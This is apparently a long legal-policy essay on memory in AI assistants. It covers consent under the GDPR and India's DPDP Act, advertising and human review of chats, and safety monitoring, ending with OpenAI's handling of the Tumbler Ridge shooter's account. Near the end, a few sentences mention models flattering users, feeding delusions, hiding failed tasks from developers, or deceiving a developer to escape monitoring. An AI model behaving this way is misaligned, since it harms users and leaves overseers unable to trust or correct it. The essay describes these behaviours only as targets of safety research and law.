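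Google relies on consent for memory under EU and UK law, but its announcement says the setting is already on, which seems contradictory. PPC Land criticised the UK launch because users who never look at their settings get memory by default. Google may show people a consent screen before memory starts, but the announcement doesn't mention one. The same notice also cites legitimate interests for customising Gemini with a user's past conversations, which would suit a default-on feature better than consent does. Google hasn't explained which uses of data each ground covers.

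Much of Europe still lacks Personal Intelligence, a more ambitious Google feature that can personalise answers with material from Gmail, Google Photos and other services. According to Google's help page, in March 2026 only paying users in the United States could get it, and they had to choose to connect their apps. By August, Google was offering it worldwide except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria.

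Less is documented about how the other three assistants differ by region. *The Compliance Trap in ChatGPT Dreaming V3* reports that Claude could search past conversations on request from August 2025 and got automatic background memory in May 2026, but that Europe didn't have the automatic version at the time. Anthropic's help page lists the default by subscription plan, with memory on for Free, Pro and Max.

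Microsoft added memory to Copilot in April 2025 and said users could choose what it remembers or opt out entirely. When Jarin and colleagues tested free Copilot accounts in 2026, Copilot saved facts without being asked to. Meta added memory to Meta AI in January 2025, at first in the United States and Canada, but had dropped long-term memory by the time of those tests.

### Did data-protection law cause the delays?

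Many users assumed that privacy law was why memory wasn't available in Europe. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *When memory will be aviable in Europe?*, one person guessed that the GDPR was "likely" the reason but couldn't see which part of memory would violate it. The post on Dreaming V3 argues that automatic memory can't fully comply with any serious privacy law, since it profiles people without their consent. As evidence, it says that all three companies had kept automatic memory out of Europe.

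That evidence was out of date when the post appeared. Google had announced Gemini's memory for the UK five weeks earlier, and the UK kept the main rules of the GDPR when it left the EU. The post also overstates its legal argument. As the post describes them, the GDPR's rules on profiling require companies to inform people, give them access to their profiles and let them object. Those duties make memory harder to build and are a good reason to show users the whole profile, but they don't prohibit memory.

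Data-protection law may have delayed these launches without prohibiting them. Most of the places that waited have the GDPR or a similar law, including Nigeria, which Google left out of Personal Intelligence and which has had such a statute since 2023. South Korea, which OpenAI left out in April 2024, also has a demanding law. A company unsure how regulators will treat a feature has a reason to launch it elsewhere first. The EU didn't change the GDPR between August 2025 and April 2026, so the law probably didn't prohibit Gemini's memory outright. Google more likely needed time to assess the risks and settle on a legal basis.

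Other laws may have contributed. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent, and Personal Intelligence combines such data. That could explain its absence from the EU, but not from the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria, where the Act doesn't apply.

OpenAI and Google didn't cite data-protection law as the reason for a delay in any of their announcements of ChatGPT's or Gemini's memory. The clearest statements from a provider are Meta's, and they were about its AI products in general rather than memory. In June 2024, the Irish data-protection authority asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta said that it therefore couldn't launch Meta AI in Europe then. The assistant launched there in March 2025. In July 2024, Meta suspended its generative AI features in Brazil, saying it was doing so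 while it dealt with the Brazilian authority's questions.

OpenAI does connect a memory default with privacy law in one case, in the United States. Improved memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI warns that the feature isn't covered by the contract that American health-privacy law requires between hospitals and their suppliers, and tells staff not to enter patients' health information when using it.

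Regional differences in memory features can also have causes unrelated to consent. According to OpenAI's page on data residency, business customers who choose to have its models run on servers in the United Arab Emirates get standard saved memories but not improved memory. The page lists image generation among the other missing features, which suggests a technical limit on what the local servers support.

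## What must a valid consent to memory cover?

In Europe, a provider needs consent to keep notes about a user's health, and in India it will need consent for nearly everything its assistant saves without being asked. Consent has to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a tap on "OK" doesn't always count. The user has to turn memory on deliberately, knowing roughly what the assistant will keep. She must be able to accept memory while refusing advertising and training, and if she refuses memory, she should lose only that feature. Several common designs fail at least one of these requirements.

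In *33 O 120/24* (2026), the regional court in Cologne (Landgericht Köln) ruled on one such design, used by My AI, a ChatGPT-based chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. Before their first chat, users saw a one-time notice and had to tap "Okay", as Pfitzer reports in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot* (2026). According to the notice, My AI keeps all content until the user deletes it, and may use what she types to improve Snap's products and personalise her experience, including the ads. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued, and on 17 September 2026 the court banned Snap from using the chats for advertising in this way. The ruling was not yet final in mid-October, according to Hesse's *Landgericht Köln* (2026).

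### Unambiguous: did the user do anything?

Consent requires a statement or a clear affirmative act. In *Planet49* (C-673/17, 2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box doesn't count, because nobody can tell whether a user who left it ticked had read it. The Cologne court applied the same rule to Snapchat's advertising preferences, where Snap had ticked all three options in advance.

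Memory that is on by default works like a pre-ticked box, so a provider can't call it consent, but may still defend it on another legal ground. Showing a banner and treating the user's next message as agreement isn't valid consent either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020* on consent reject scrolling and swiping as signs of agreement, and a user who types another question is probably not responding to the banner. A screen with two equally prominent buttons, "Turn on memory" and "Not now", would be acceptable.

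For health data, the user's consent must also be explicit. Föhlisch explains in *LG Köln* that the Cologne court held this applies even when the user volunteers the information. Snap had argued that it processed no sensitive data and could rely on legitimate interests. The judges pointed out that My AI invited users to ask all sorts of questions, and that Snapchat is open to children from the age of 13. Snap advised users on a privacy page not to share sensitive information, but the court considered this a non-binding tip that most users would never see. The case was about advertising, but this part of the reasoning would apply equally to a saved note about a pregnancy.

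### Free: what does a refusal cost?

A user consents freely only if she can refuse without losing something unrelated. In *Meta*, the EU Court held that people must be able to refuse individual uses of their data that the contract doesn't require, without giving up the whole service. A simple memory switch passes this test quite easily, since a user who leaves it off can still use the assistant and loses only the memory she declined.

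The test is harder to pass when one switch controls several things. If the woman with the meal plan can keep her old chats only by also accepting a profile drawn from them, she may accept the profile just to keep her recipes. Her agreement would then be weak evidence that she wants to be profiled.

Pressure can also come from the user's situation. The EDPB doubts that employees can usually consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. A company that gives its staff an assistant with memory should therefore look for another legal basis. The EDPB's guidelines on deceptive design also warn against "emotional steering". A companion app whose character sounds hurt when a user declines to be remembered would be a clear case of it.

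### Specific: one button for several purposes

Snap's "Okay" covered product improvement, personalisation and advertising together. A user who wanted My AI to remember her tastes but not to advertise to her could not accept one without the other at that point. The GDPR's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, presume that consent is not freely given if people can't agree to different uses separately when that would be appropriate.

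The wording of each purpose matters too. *Opinion 03/2013* of the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, gives "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. "To personalise your experience" is hardly more precise. "To keep notes on what you tell the assistant and use them in later chats" is much more precise.

Companies have a commercial reason to prefer a single button for all consent. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The same may well happen with memory, although users benefit more from a good memory than from a tracking cookie.

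The law doesn't require a new consent for every fact, because users consent to a purpose. A user can agree once that the assistant may keep notes on her food preferences, and that agreement covers what she says about mushrooms in March and about coriander in May.

### Informed: at sign-up, or each time?

The EDPB lists what people need to know before they can consent, including who the controller is, the purpose of each use, the type of data and the right to withdraw. Snapchat's users must agree to its privacy policy and terms before opening an account. A provider that sought consent to memory through such documents would breach Article 7, which requires a request for consent to be separate from other matters. South Korea's regulator similarly refused to treat logging in to Scatter Lab's app as agreement to a new use of data.

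Sign-up notices also come too early. A woman who opens an account in January can't judge whether she will want the company to store what she tells it in June about her pregnancy.

Longer notices don't solve this. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information, described a "transparency paradox" in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011). A notice that accurately describes what a company does with data is too long for people to read, and shortening it until they will read it removes the details that matter.

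Asking the user before saving each memory avoids the paradox, because the user sees the actual note. "Save 'The user is pregnant' for later chats?" is about as specific and informed as a request can be. But if ChatGPT saved memories at the rate found in Dash and colleagues' sample, these requests would interrupt the user about once every eleven prompts, and people soon stop reading repeated requests. *Android Permissions* (2012), by Felt, Ha and colleagues, found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to permissions during installation, even though these appeared only once per app.

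A provider could instead show all its suggestions at the end of a conversation, each with an unticked box. This works for short notes but works badly for a profile that a background process keeps rewriting, as OpenAI's dreaming does, because there is no natural moment to ask and each new version changes many things at once. For such a profile, a provider could at most obtain consent for the process as a whole and then show users each change.

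### Conclusions that nobody has drawn yet

Consent to inferences is even harder to call informed. When the woman turned memory on, neither she nor the provider knew that the assistant would later infer that money was tight.

She can still agree to a type of conclusion. "The assistant may work out your budget from your chats and suggest cheaper recipes" states the purpose and the type of data, as the EDPB's list requires. She won't know in advance what the assistant will conclude, but she doesn't know what she will say in future chats either. For ordinary inferences this should be enough, provided she can see the results and correct them. "The assistant may learn about you" is not enough, because it would allow guesses about her marriage as well as her groceries.

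Consent is harder to ask for when the memory concerns health. Suppose a user has asked about folic acid and morning sickness. To ask "Shall I remember that you're pregnant?", the assistant must already have inferred that she is, and the GDPR treats that inference as health data. The question may also reveal the pregnancy to anyone who can see her screen. It would be safer to ask first whether the assistant may remember health information at all, and to leave health out of memory until she agrees. Claude's setting for sensitive subjects comes close to this. The description of such a setting would need to mention inferences, because consent to remembering what a user says about her health does not cover what the system infers.

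*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposes that before drawing a high-risk inference, a company should have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the method is reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. A single guess about someone's grocery budget may not be risky enough to qualify, but the company would have trouble defending its data and method, since the debt belonged to her brother. The proposal is not law. Its advantage over consent is that it tests the inference itself, which a user can't do when agreeing in advance.

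### Does consent ask too much of people?

Many privacy scholars think that even well-designed consent overloads people. Daniel Solove made the best-known version of this argument in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). He argued that people seldom read privacy notices, often misjudge the ones they do read, and deal with too many companies to manage each one. He also argued that much of the harm comes from combining facts that were harmless when the person disclosed them, so she can't weigh that harm when she consents. McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American who read the policy of every website she visited would spend more than 200 hours a year doing so.

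The point about combining facts applies to assistants with unusual force, since a profile drawn from fifty conversations does exactly that.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum proposes an alternative, contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is appropriate if it respects the norms of the setting the information came from. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. If a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she is pregnant, he can tell a colleague who is treating her without breaking those terms, but he can't tell her employer.

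In the meal-plan example, this test gives different results from consent. The assistant could leave raw-milk cheese out of next week's menu without asking, because she mentioned the pregnancy to get safe food. It could not tell a pram maker about the pregnancy, even if she had once tapped "Okay" under a notice that mentioned ads. Both results seem right, or at least closer to what most users would want than the results consent gives.

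A general assistant is used in many settings. People use the same text box as a doctor, an accountant and a friend, often within an hour, and there are no settled norms for what it should remember. A provider could separate the settings, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered projects with their own memories. But someone still has to decide which information belongs in which setting, and if the model does this, it may do it badly. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 revealed private information in 39 per cent of the cases where people would not have. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models are probably better, but a user who disagrees with a model's judgement would still want a way to overrule it.

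Consent can also be defended more generally. Solove wrote mainly about American law, where a notice and a click can permit almost anything. Under the GDPR, a company with valid consent must still keep data to a minimum and treat people fairly, so consent is one safeguard among several. Solove himself would keep a role for consent. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he suggests that the law treat most privacy consent as partly fictional and give it only limited effect, while requiring companies not to betray people's reasonable expectations or expose them to unreasonable risks.

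European law already contains some of Nissenbaum's idea. Users' reasonable expectations count in the balancing test for legitimate interests, and Article 6(4) of the GDPR makes the context of collection relevant to whether a company may reuse data. It would be sensible to judge everyday notes by expectations and context, and to save consent for the few decisions that people can actually make, such as whether to allow notes about health or ads based on old chats. That would be hard under India's Act, which provides few legal grounds for processing data besides consent.

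### Advertising from old chats

OpenAI's advertising plans show how separate consent for one purpose can work. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI's European privacy policy sets out three options for users of the free version and the cheap Go subscription.

| Option | Data used to choose ads | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads | Account details, content, usage, device and past chats | Consent |
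| Generic ads | Current chat, location, time of day and type of device | Legitimate interests |
| Free without ads, with unspecified "additional restrictions" | None | Not stated |

Users of the Plus and Pro plans see no ads. OpenAI may also use information from advertisers and data partners, such as what someone has bought, to personalise ads.

LfD Niedersachsen (2026), the data-protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, warned on 1 October of the risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots. Hamburg's authority published advice at about the same time. According to Stiftung Datenschutz's *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026* (2026), which summarises both, OpenAI would build personality profiles only of users who opt in, using their current and past chats, device information and usage data. The version without personalised ads would involve no profiles.

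As described, this design is better than Snap's because the user makes a separate choice about ads, and nothing happens to her old chats until she makes it. Whether she chooses freely depends partly on those unspecified restrictions. In *Opinion 08/2024*, the EDPB advised that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent if the only alternative to behavioural advertising is to pay, and recommended a free version with less intrusive ads. OpenAI's generic ads fit that advice. The data partners are a weaker point, because consent in favour of unnamed "partners" is too vague, according to a headline in DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026).

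Health data is the greater problem for both kinds of ads. A profile built from past chats will include illnesses unless OpenAI filters them out, so the opt-in would have to be explicit and mention them. Generic ads have no opt-in. If the woman asks which cheeses are safe in pregnancy and the system picks an ad to match, it is using health data on the basis of legitimate interests, which Article 9 doesn't allow. When OpenAI announced its first test of ads in the United States in January 2026, it said the ads would not appear near subjects such as health and politics. If OpenAI does the same in Europe and the filter works, most of this problem goes away.

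Memory lets an assistant choose ads based on a year of conversations about a user's pregnancy, debts and quarrels, whereas an advertiser who buys space next to a search result learns, at most, that somebody searched for something. According to Cornelißen, advertisers receive only aggregated reports, so the concern is more that OpenAI will use her pregnancy to influence what she buys than that advertisers will read about it.

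### Training, and the people who read chats

Whether AI training requires consent is a separate legal debate. In May 2025, Cologne's higher regional court refused to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram data (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Meta had notified users and let them object, but had not asked for their express consent, according to PwC. In *AI hot mess*, Pesch (2025), a law professor who followed the litigation, criticises shortcomings in the German rulings on Meta's training. Even supporters of the Cologne decision should hesitate to extend it to assistants, because it concerned public posts rather than private conversations about matters such as a pregnancy.

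Training can also involve human readers. In September 2026, Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to improve the model by reading real ChatGPT conversations, some complete and some containing sensitive details. The contractors rated and criticised ChatGPT's replies, and internal documents show them teaching it to flatter users less and not to present itself as human. They were not looking for criminals or users in danger, so OpenAI can't defend this work as safety monitoring of its users, even if a less flattering model is safer.

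OpenAI removes usernames and tries to filter out personal information before contractors see a chat, though its page on the filter warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, above the prompt, reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes reveals what she has used ChatGPT for and roughly where she lives. A contractor rating an answer about something else can therefore see a note that the assistant saved to plan someone's meals.

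Agreeing to memory doesn't cover letting people read the chats. OpenAI has a separate setting for model improvement, but it is on by default, so in Europe it can't count as consent and OpenAI needs another legal basis for the reading. OpenAI must also tell users that humans may read their chats. When 404 Media, the news site that published Cox's report, asked where it does so, the company didn't answer, and pointed to a help page only after publication. The duty to inform users remains even if names are removed from the chats because, as Constantin notes, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them.

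Google includes a line in Gemini about human review of some saved chats. Anthropic's approach is closer to valid consent. It confirmed that people also review Claude conversations to improve its models, but only for users who have switched that on and only after account identifiers are removed.

Users can't check such assurances themselves because they don't see which models were trained on their chats or which employees can open those chats. A company could make its assurances more convincing by letting an outside auditor examine its access records.

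### The brother, and everyone in the mailbox

All of this assumes that the person who consents is the person the data is about. But when a user tells an assistant about her brother's debt, he hasn't seen a consent screen. The GDPR, like Indian law, exempts the sister's purely personal activities, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant, so the company is responsible for any note it keeps about him.

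The provider would normally also have to tell the brother about the note. Article 14 of the GDPR requires a company that obtains someone's data from another person to inform them, usually within a month. Here, informing him would do harm by revealing that his sister had been discussing his debts. The article makes exceptions, for instance where informing people would take disproportionate effort, and providers presumably rely on them. He therefore has rights over a note he will probably never hear of, so the assistant would protect him best by not writing it.

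The problem grows when an agent has access to a mailbox. If she connects one to her email, the agent can read what her brother wrote about his creditors, what a friend wrote about her divorce, and every message from people she barely knows. None of these people has consented. Her brother chose to confide in someone who might repeat what he said, but a person who emails a friend doesn't expect a technology company to analyse the message.

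Ireland's Data Protection Commission issued its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* on 4 December 2026, after several weeks of talks with unnamed global technology companies for which it is the lead EU regulator. According to the regulator, agents connected to email and direct messages gain access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of the most private data about a person, and people who write to the user are unlikely to know that an agent is involved.

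Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data that their agents or other personalised tools extracted from private messages. The regulator says it has secured clear commitments from them not to. It considers such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and "not compliant with the GDPR". It will work to ensure the companies keep their commitments and will take further action if necessary.

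The Data Protection Commission takes a less absolute position on special-category data. It warns that connecting an agent to apps that hold health data carries significant risks, and has told the companies that they may use such data for training only in full compliance with the GDPR. Several have committed not to use it at all, and the regulator is still discussing this and other issues with the companies. It also reminds people of their right to opt out of AI training and encourages them to learn how each company's opt-out works.

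This is the firmest position any European regulator has taken on agents and private messages, and the regulator took it before the training happened. It also leaves no obvious way for the user's consent to permit the use of private messages, which makes sense because she could at most agree to the use of her own half of the correspondence.

The commitments have limits. The regulator has not published their wording, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, an agent's summary of someone's email counts as a private communication. An opt-out setting is also of little use to people without an account, although the GDPR may still give them a right to object.

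Most importantly, the statement is about training. The regulator says this itself, and adds that it and its European counterparts will continue to assess other issues with agents. An agent that reads the brother's email and saves "The user's brother owes money to three banks" for later conversations hasn't trained a model, so the commitments don't prevent that note. The provider would have to justify the note under legitimate interests, using the same weak arguments as before, even though the brother doesn't know that anyone but his sister has read his email.

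## Can a provider keep and read chats for safety without consent?

A provider can usually keep and read chats for safety without consent. European law lets it check chats for misuse on the basis of legitimate interests, and in India private companies can probably use the DPDP Act's exemption for preventing and detecting offences. But no legal ground in Europe clearly covers systematic monitoring for suicide risk, because those chats contain health data. In India, it is doubtful whether a provider may check chats for harmful behaviour by the model if nobody has broken a law.

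Some people worry that consent rules undermine safety. They argue that a provider must keep conversations and be able to read them to catch people who are planning violence or fraud. Under a consent-first law, they say, the provider could keep only what users agree to, and people with something to hide would refuse. Safety monitoring would then cover the harmless users and miss the dangerous ones.

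Providers can run some safety checks without keeping the conversation. A classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories such as "threat" and "harmless", can examine a message while the assistant prepares its reply, and the provider can block the reply without storing anything. But providers need some stored records to review a conversation later, notice a plan that develops over several weeks, or recognise a person they have already banned.

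Dangerous users who plan ahead would probably refuse consent too. Someone in a crisis may never open the settings page, but a safety check is weak if its target can switch it off, even if few people do. Consent is also a poor legal fit because users can withdraw it at any time, and the EDPB's guidelines on consent call it unfair to ask for consent while actually relying on another ground.

The GDPR does not limit providers to keeping only what users accept, and Indian law does so only in part.

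### What the GDPR allows

The GDPR's recitals name fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. In the *Meta* case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Facebook had a legitimate interest in keeping its network secure, but left the German court to decide whether Facebook needed data from outside websites for that. A provider has a similar interest in stopping people from using its assistant to write phishing emails or plan an attack.

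A company with a legitimate interest in security must still show that its use of data is necessary and pass the balancing test under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) on legitimate interests, as A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest* points out. CIPL (2024), a privacy think tank funded by its corporate members, replied that the EDPB was reading the recitals too restrictively and that companies need room to adapt as threats change. The EDPB adopted the final version on 10 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

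CIPL is right that a provider can't list every kind of attack in advance, which is a reason for flexibility about what to look for. But the balancing test mostly concerns how many people's chats the provider reads and what it does with those chats afterwards. A provider that screens messages automatically and shows reviewers only the flagged ones has a good case. One that let employees browse conversations for signs of trouble would probably fail the test, since a less intrusive method is available.

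When a provider monitors chats on the basis of legitimate interests, a user who has asked how to poison a colleague without leaving traces can't stop the monitoring by objecting, because the provider has compelling reasons to continue. If the monitoring relied on consent, that user could stop it by withdrawing consent.

Passing chats to the police is harder to justify. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) in the *Meta* case held that a private company like Meta cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police to prevent, detect and prosecute crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business. It can share the information where the law obliges it to. Clifford Chance's *European Court of Justice in Facebook Ruling Clarifies Interplay* (2023) highlights this in its title as a challenge to companies that rely on legitimate interests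 for such disclosures.

The ruling seems to conflict with recital 50 of the GDPR, which treats reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security, in individual cases, as a legitimate interest. They are consistent if the Court meant only the systematic collection of data for police use. On that reading, a provider may screen chats to protect its own service and report a murder plan it finds, but may not build an archive in case the police find it useful. The Court didn't make this distinction itself, so a cautious provider would look for a legal duty to rely on.

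Some laws require people or companies to report threats, though these duties vary by country. Germany's criminal code punishes people who receive credible information about a planned murder while it can still be prevented and don't report it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether an AI assistant counts as a hosting service is unsettled. Both duties begin once somebody knows about the threat, and neither requires a company to search for threats. The Digital Services Act also prohibits governments from imposing a general monitoring duty on the services it covers.

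The legal duty must also come from EU law or the law of a member state. A Californian or Canadian law requiring OpenAI to report certain conversations wouldn't in itself give the company a legal ground for reporting a user in Lyon.

Article 6 also allows data use necessary to protect someone's vital interests, which in practice means their life. This ground suits emergencies, such as giving an ambulance service the address of a user who says she has taken an overdose, but not routine screening of all users. Meta tried to rely on it, and the Court held that a commercial social network could not use the protection of life to justify processing data in a purely abstract and preventive way. The Court would probably rule the same way on an AI company.

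### A conversation about suicide

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she has stopped taking her antidepressants and wants to die. Her message is health data, so the provider needs an exception under Article 9 to keep or read it, and Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests.

Explicit consent would work, but the people most at risk may refuse or never see the request. The exception for protecting life covers a user who is unconscious and can't consent, but probably not one who is typing, even if she is too distressed to think about privacy settings. Another exception, for substantial public interest, applies only if an EU or national law provides for the use and protects the people concerned, so a company can't declare such an interest itself.

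One such law, the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018*, allows organisations to use health data without consent to protect people at risk, for example where asking for consent would undermine the protection. A separate provision covers preventing or detecting unlawful acts. The first provision may not cover every suicidal adult, because it defines an adult at risk as someone who has needs for care and support and can't protect themselves. In the EU, the answer depends on whether the user's country has a suitable law.

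A regulator is very unlikely to object if the assistant answers the woman's message with sympathy and a helpline number, since it is using what she said to reply to her, which is arguably what she wanted. An objection is more likely if the provider attaches a suicide-risk score to her account, keeps it for months and lets a reviewer read the conversation. She never asked for any of this, and the score might affect how the company treats her later.

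Monitoring for violent extremism has the same problem, because an extremist's chats are likely to reveal their political opinions or religion, which are both special-category data. Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private company may also use data about criminal offences only if EU or national law authorises it. An internal label such as "suspected of planning an attack" may well fall under this rule.

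The conflict argument is therefore partly right about Europe. The GDPR doesn't stop a provider from looking for fraud or hacking, but it leaves the provider in the weakest legal position for conversations in which somebody may die. The EU could fix this with a provision like the British one, without weakening consent for memory or advertising.

### India's exemption for offences

Section 7 of India's DPDP Act has no general ground for safety or security. It does allow a company to use data without consent to respond to a medical emergency that threatens someone's life or health, even if that person could consent. A provider in India can therefore act on the woman's message more easily than one in France. But the exception is for responding to an emergency, which is different from screening millions of chats to find one.

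The more important provision is section 17(1)(c), which covers the use of data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences and other breaches of Indian law. If it applies, the provider needs neither consent nor a use listed in section 7, and users lose their rights to access and erasure. The special rules for children also do not apply. The provider remains responsible for the data and must keep it secure.

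The exemption doesn't mention the police, though its wording sounds as if it was meant for them. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *FAQs* (2025) lists it among the situations in which a Data Fiduciary can process data without consent, and doesn't suggest that only the state can use it. The neighbouring provisions support this reading. Section 17(1)(b) is limited to courts, tribunals and other bodies with certain legal functions, and section 17(2)(a) to state bodies that the government names. Parliament evidently knew how to restrict an exemption to public authorities and didn't do so here.

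The Act's history suggests a narrower reading of section 17(1)(c). The government's 2022 draft would have let companies use data without consent for preventing fraud and for network and information security, but the final Act dropped both provisions. The draft also contained a similar exemption for offences, so those provisions would have been partly unnecessary if that exemption already covered such uses. A court could also require any use under section 17(1)(c) to be proportionate, because India's Supreme Court has recognised privacy as a fundamental right since 2017.

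The text of section 17 is the better guide, so private providers can probably use the exemption. The exemption may be too generous. A company looking for offences need only use data "in the interest of" detecting them, whereas the clause on enforcing legal claims requires the use to be "necessary". A loose reading would allow a provider to keep every conversation indefinitely in case one turned out to concern a crime. No regulator has had to rule on the exemption, because section 17 is not yet in force.

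An exemption for offences generally doesn't cover attempted suicide in India, because the new criminal code, in force since July 2024, no longer punishes it unless it is done to pressure a public servant. A provider that wants to look for suicidal users must therefore interpret the medical-emergency provision broadly or ask for consent.

Harmful behaviour by the model is another gap. An assistant may flatter a user into quitting his job, encourage his belief that his neighbours are spying on him, or hide from its developer that it has failed a task. Such behaviour is among the things safety researchers most want to find, but it isn't necessarily illegal. The provider can check each answer before sending it, because the user sent his message to get a good answer, but it needs another justification to read the conversation a week later to find out why the model went wrong.

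The Act's exemption for research and statistics is the best candidate for allowing a provider to keep and read chats for safety without consent. According to Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, the exemption applies if the data is necessary for the research, the company meets the prescribed standards, and the data isn't used to make a decision about a particular person. A team that studied 10,000 conversations to measure how often the model flatters people could meet these conditions. But if the team discovered that one user was in danger, the exemption would not allow it to act on that discovery.

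Indian law is clearer than the GDPR about disclosures to the police. India's code of criminal procedure requires anyone who learns that another person intends to commit murder or certain other serious crimes to inform the police or a magistrate, unless they have a reasonable excuse. Section 7 of the DPDP Act permits disclosures to the state that Indian law requires. A company whose reviewer has read a credible murder plan would therefore have trouble arguing that privacy law prevented it from reporting the plan.

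| What the provider wants to do | European Union | India (from May 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Block fraud and phishing | Legitimate interests | Probably the exemption for offences |
| Have a person read a flagged plan for violence | Legitimate interests, but doubtful if the chat reveals religion, politics or health | Probably the exemption for offences |
| Tell the police about one credible murder plan | A legal duty in some countries, otherwise arguable | A legal duty |
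| Mark an account as a suicide risk | Explicit consent, unless a national law allows it | Consent, or the medical-emergency provision if there is one |
| Study whether the model flatters users | Legitimate interests for ordinary chats | Research exemption, if it leads to no decision about the user |

### Laws that require monitoring, records or reports

Some laws require a form of safety monitoring rather than just permitting it. This matters for consent because providers can't let users opt out of monitoring that the law requires. These duties are narrower than the conflict argument suggests, and providers can meet most of them without archiving everyone's chats.

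The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must assess and reduce those risks. They must also track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system caused directly or indirectly. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act have ten days to make a first report if their model was involved in a death.

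A provider can't report an incident without knowing what its model told the user, so it needs some way to recover the relevant conversation. The EU AI Act doesn't require providers to store all other conversations, and the GDPR still applies. The duty to document incidents is therefore a good reason to preserve a chat once something has gone wrong, but not to keep chats unrelated to an incident.

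The AI Act requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants. A general chat assistant isn't normally one of them. The EU has also moved to postpone the high-risk rules, which were originally due in August 2026.

California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, prohibits companies from offering one unless they have a protocol for dealing with suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report the number of these referrals each year, without personal information. To comply, a provider has to detect and count these messages but doesn't have to keep them.

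Memory may help bring an assistant under SB 243, which defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". This is much easier for a system that remembers the user. The law excludes software used only for customer service or certain other business tasks, but a general assistant that people also talk to about their loneliness might well qualify.

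The other Californian law, SB 53, requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and significantly increases the risk of catastrophe. India's exemption for offences may not cover this kind of harmful model behaviour. But SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so one user planning a school shooting would probably not trigger the reporting requirement.

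India requires companies to keep technical records but doesn't require monitoring. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, directs them to keep logs of their computer systems for 180 days. The law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas thinks a platform could cite this duty to justify keeping technical information about a user's session, provided it keeps no more than necessary. These logs show when someone connected and from what address. The separate one-year retention rule may cover the conversations themselves, but it reserves those records for purposes connected with the state, so a company couldn't use them freely for its own safety checks.

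### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then took her own life. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June and hadn't told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter on 26 February that an automated system had detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that the conversations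 described scenarios involving gun violence and that some employees wanted to alert the Canadian authorities. The RCMP, Canada's national police, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the same account today under criteria it had since made more flexible, which no longer require a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary also said that the shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account, which the company's system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI found it only after the shooter's name became public.

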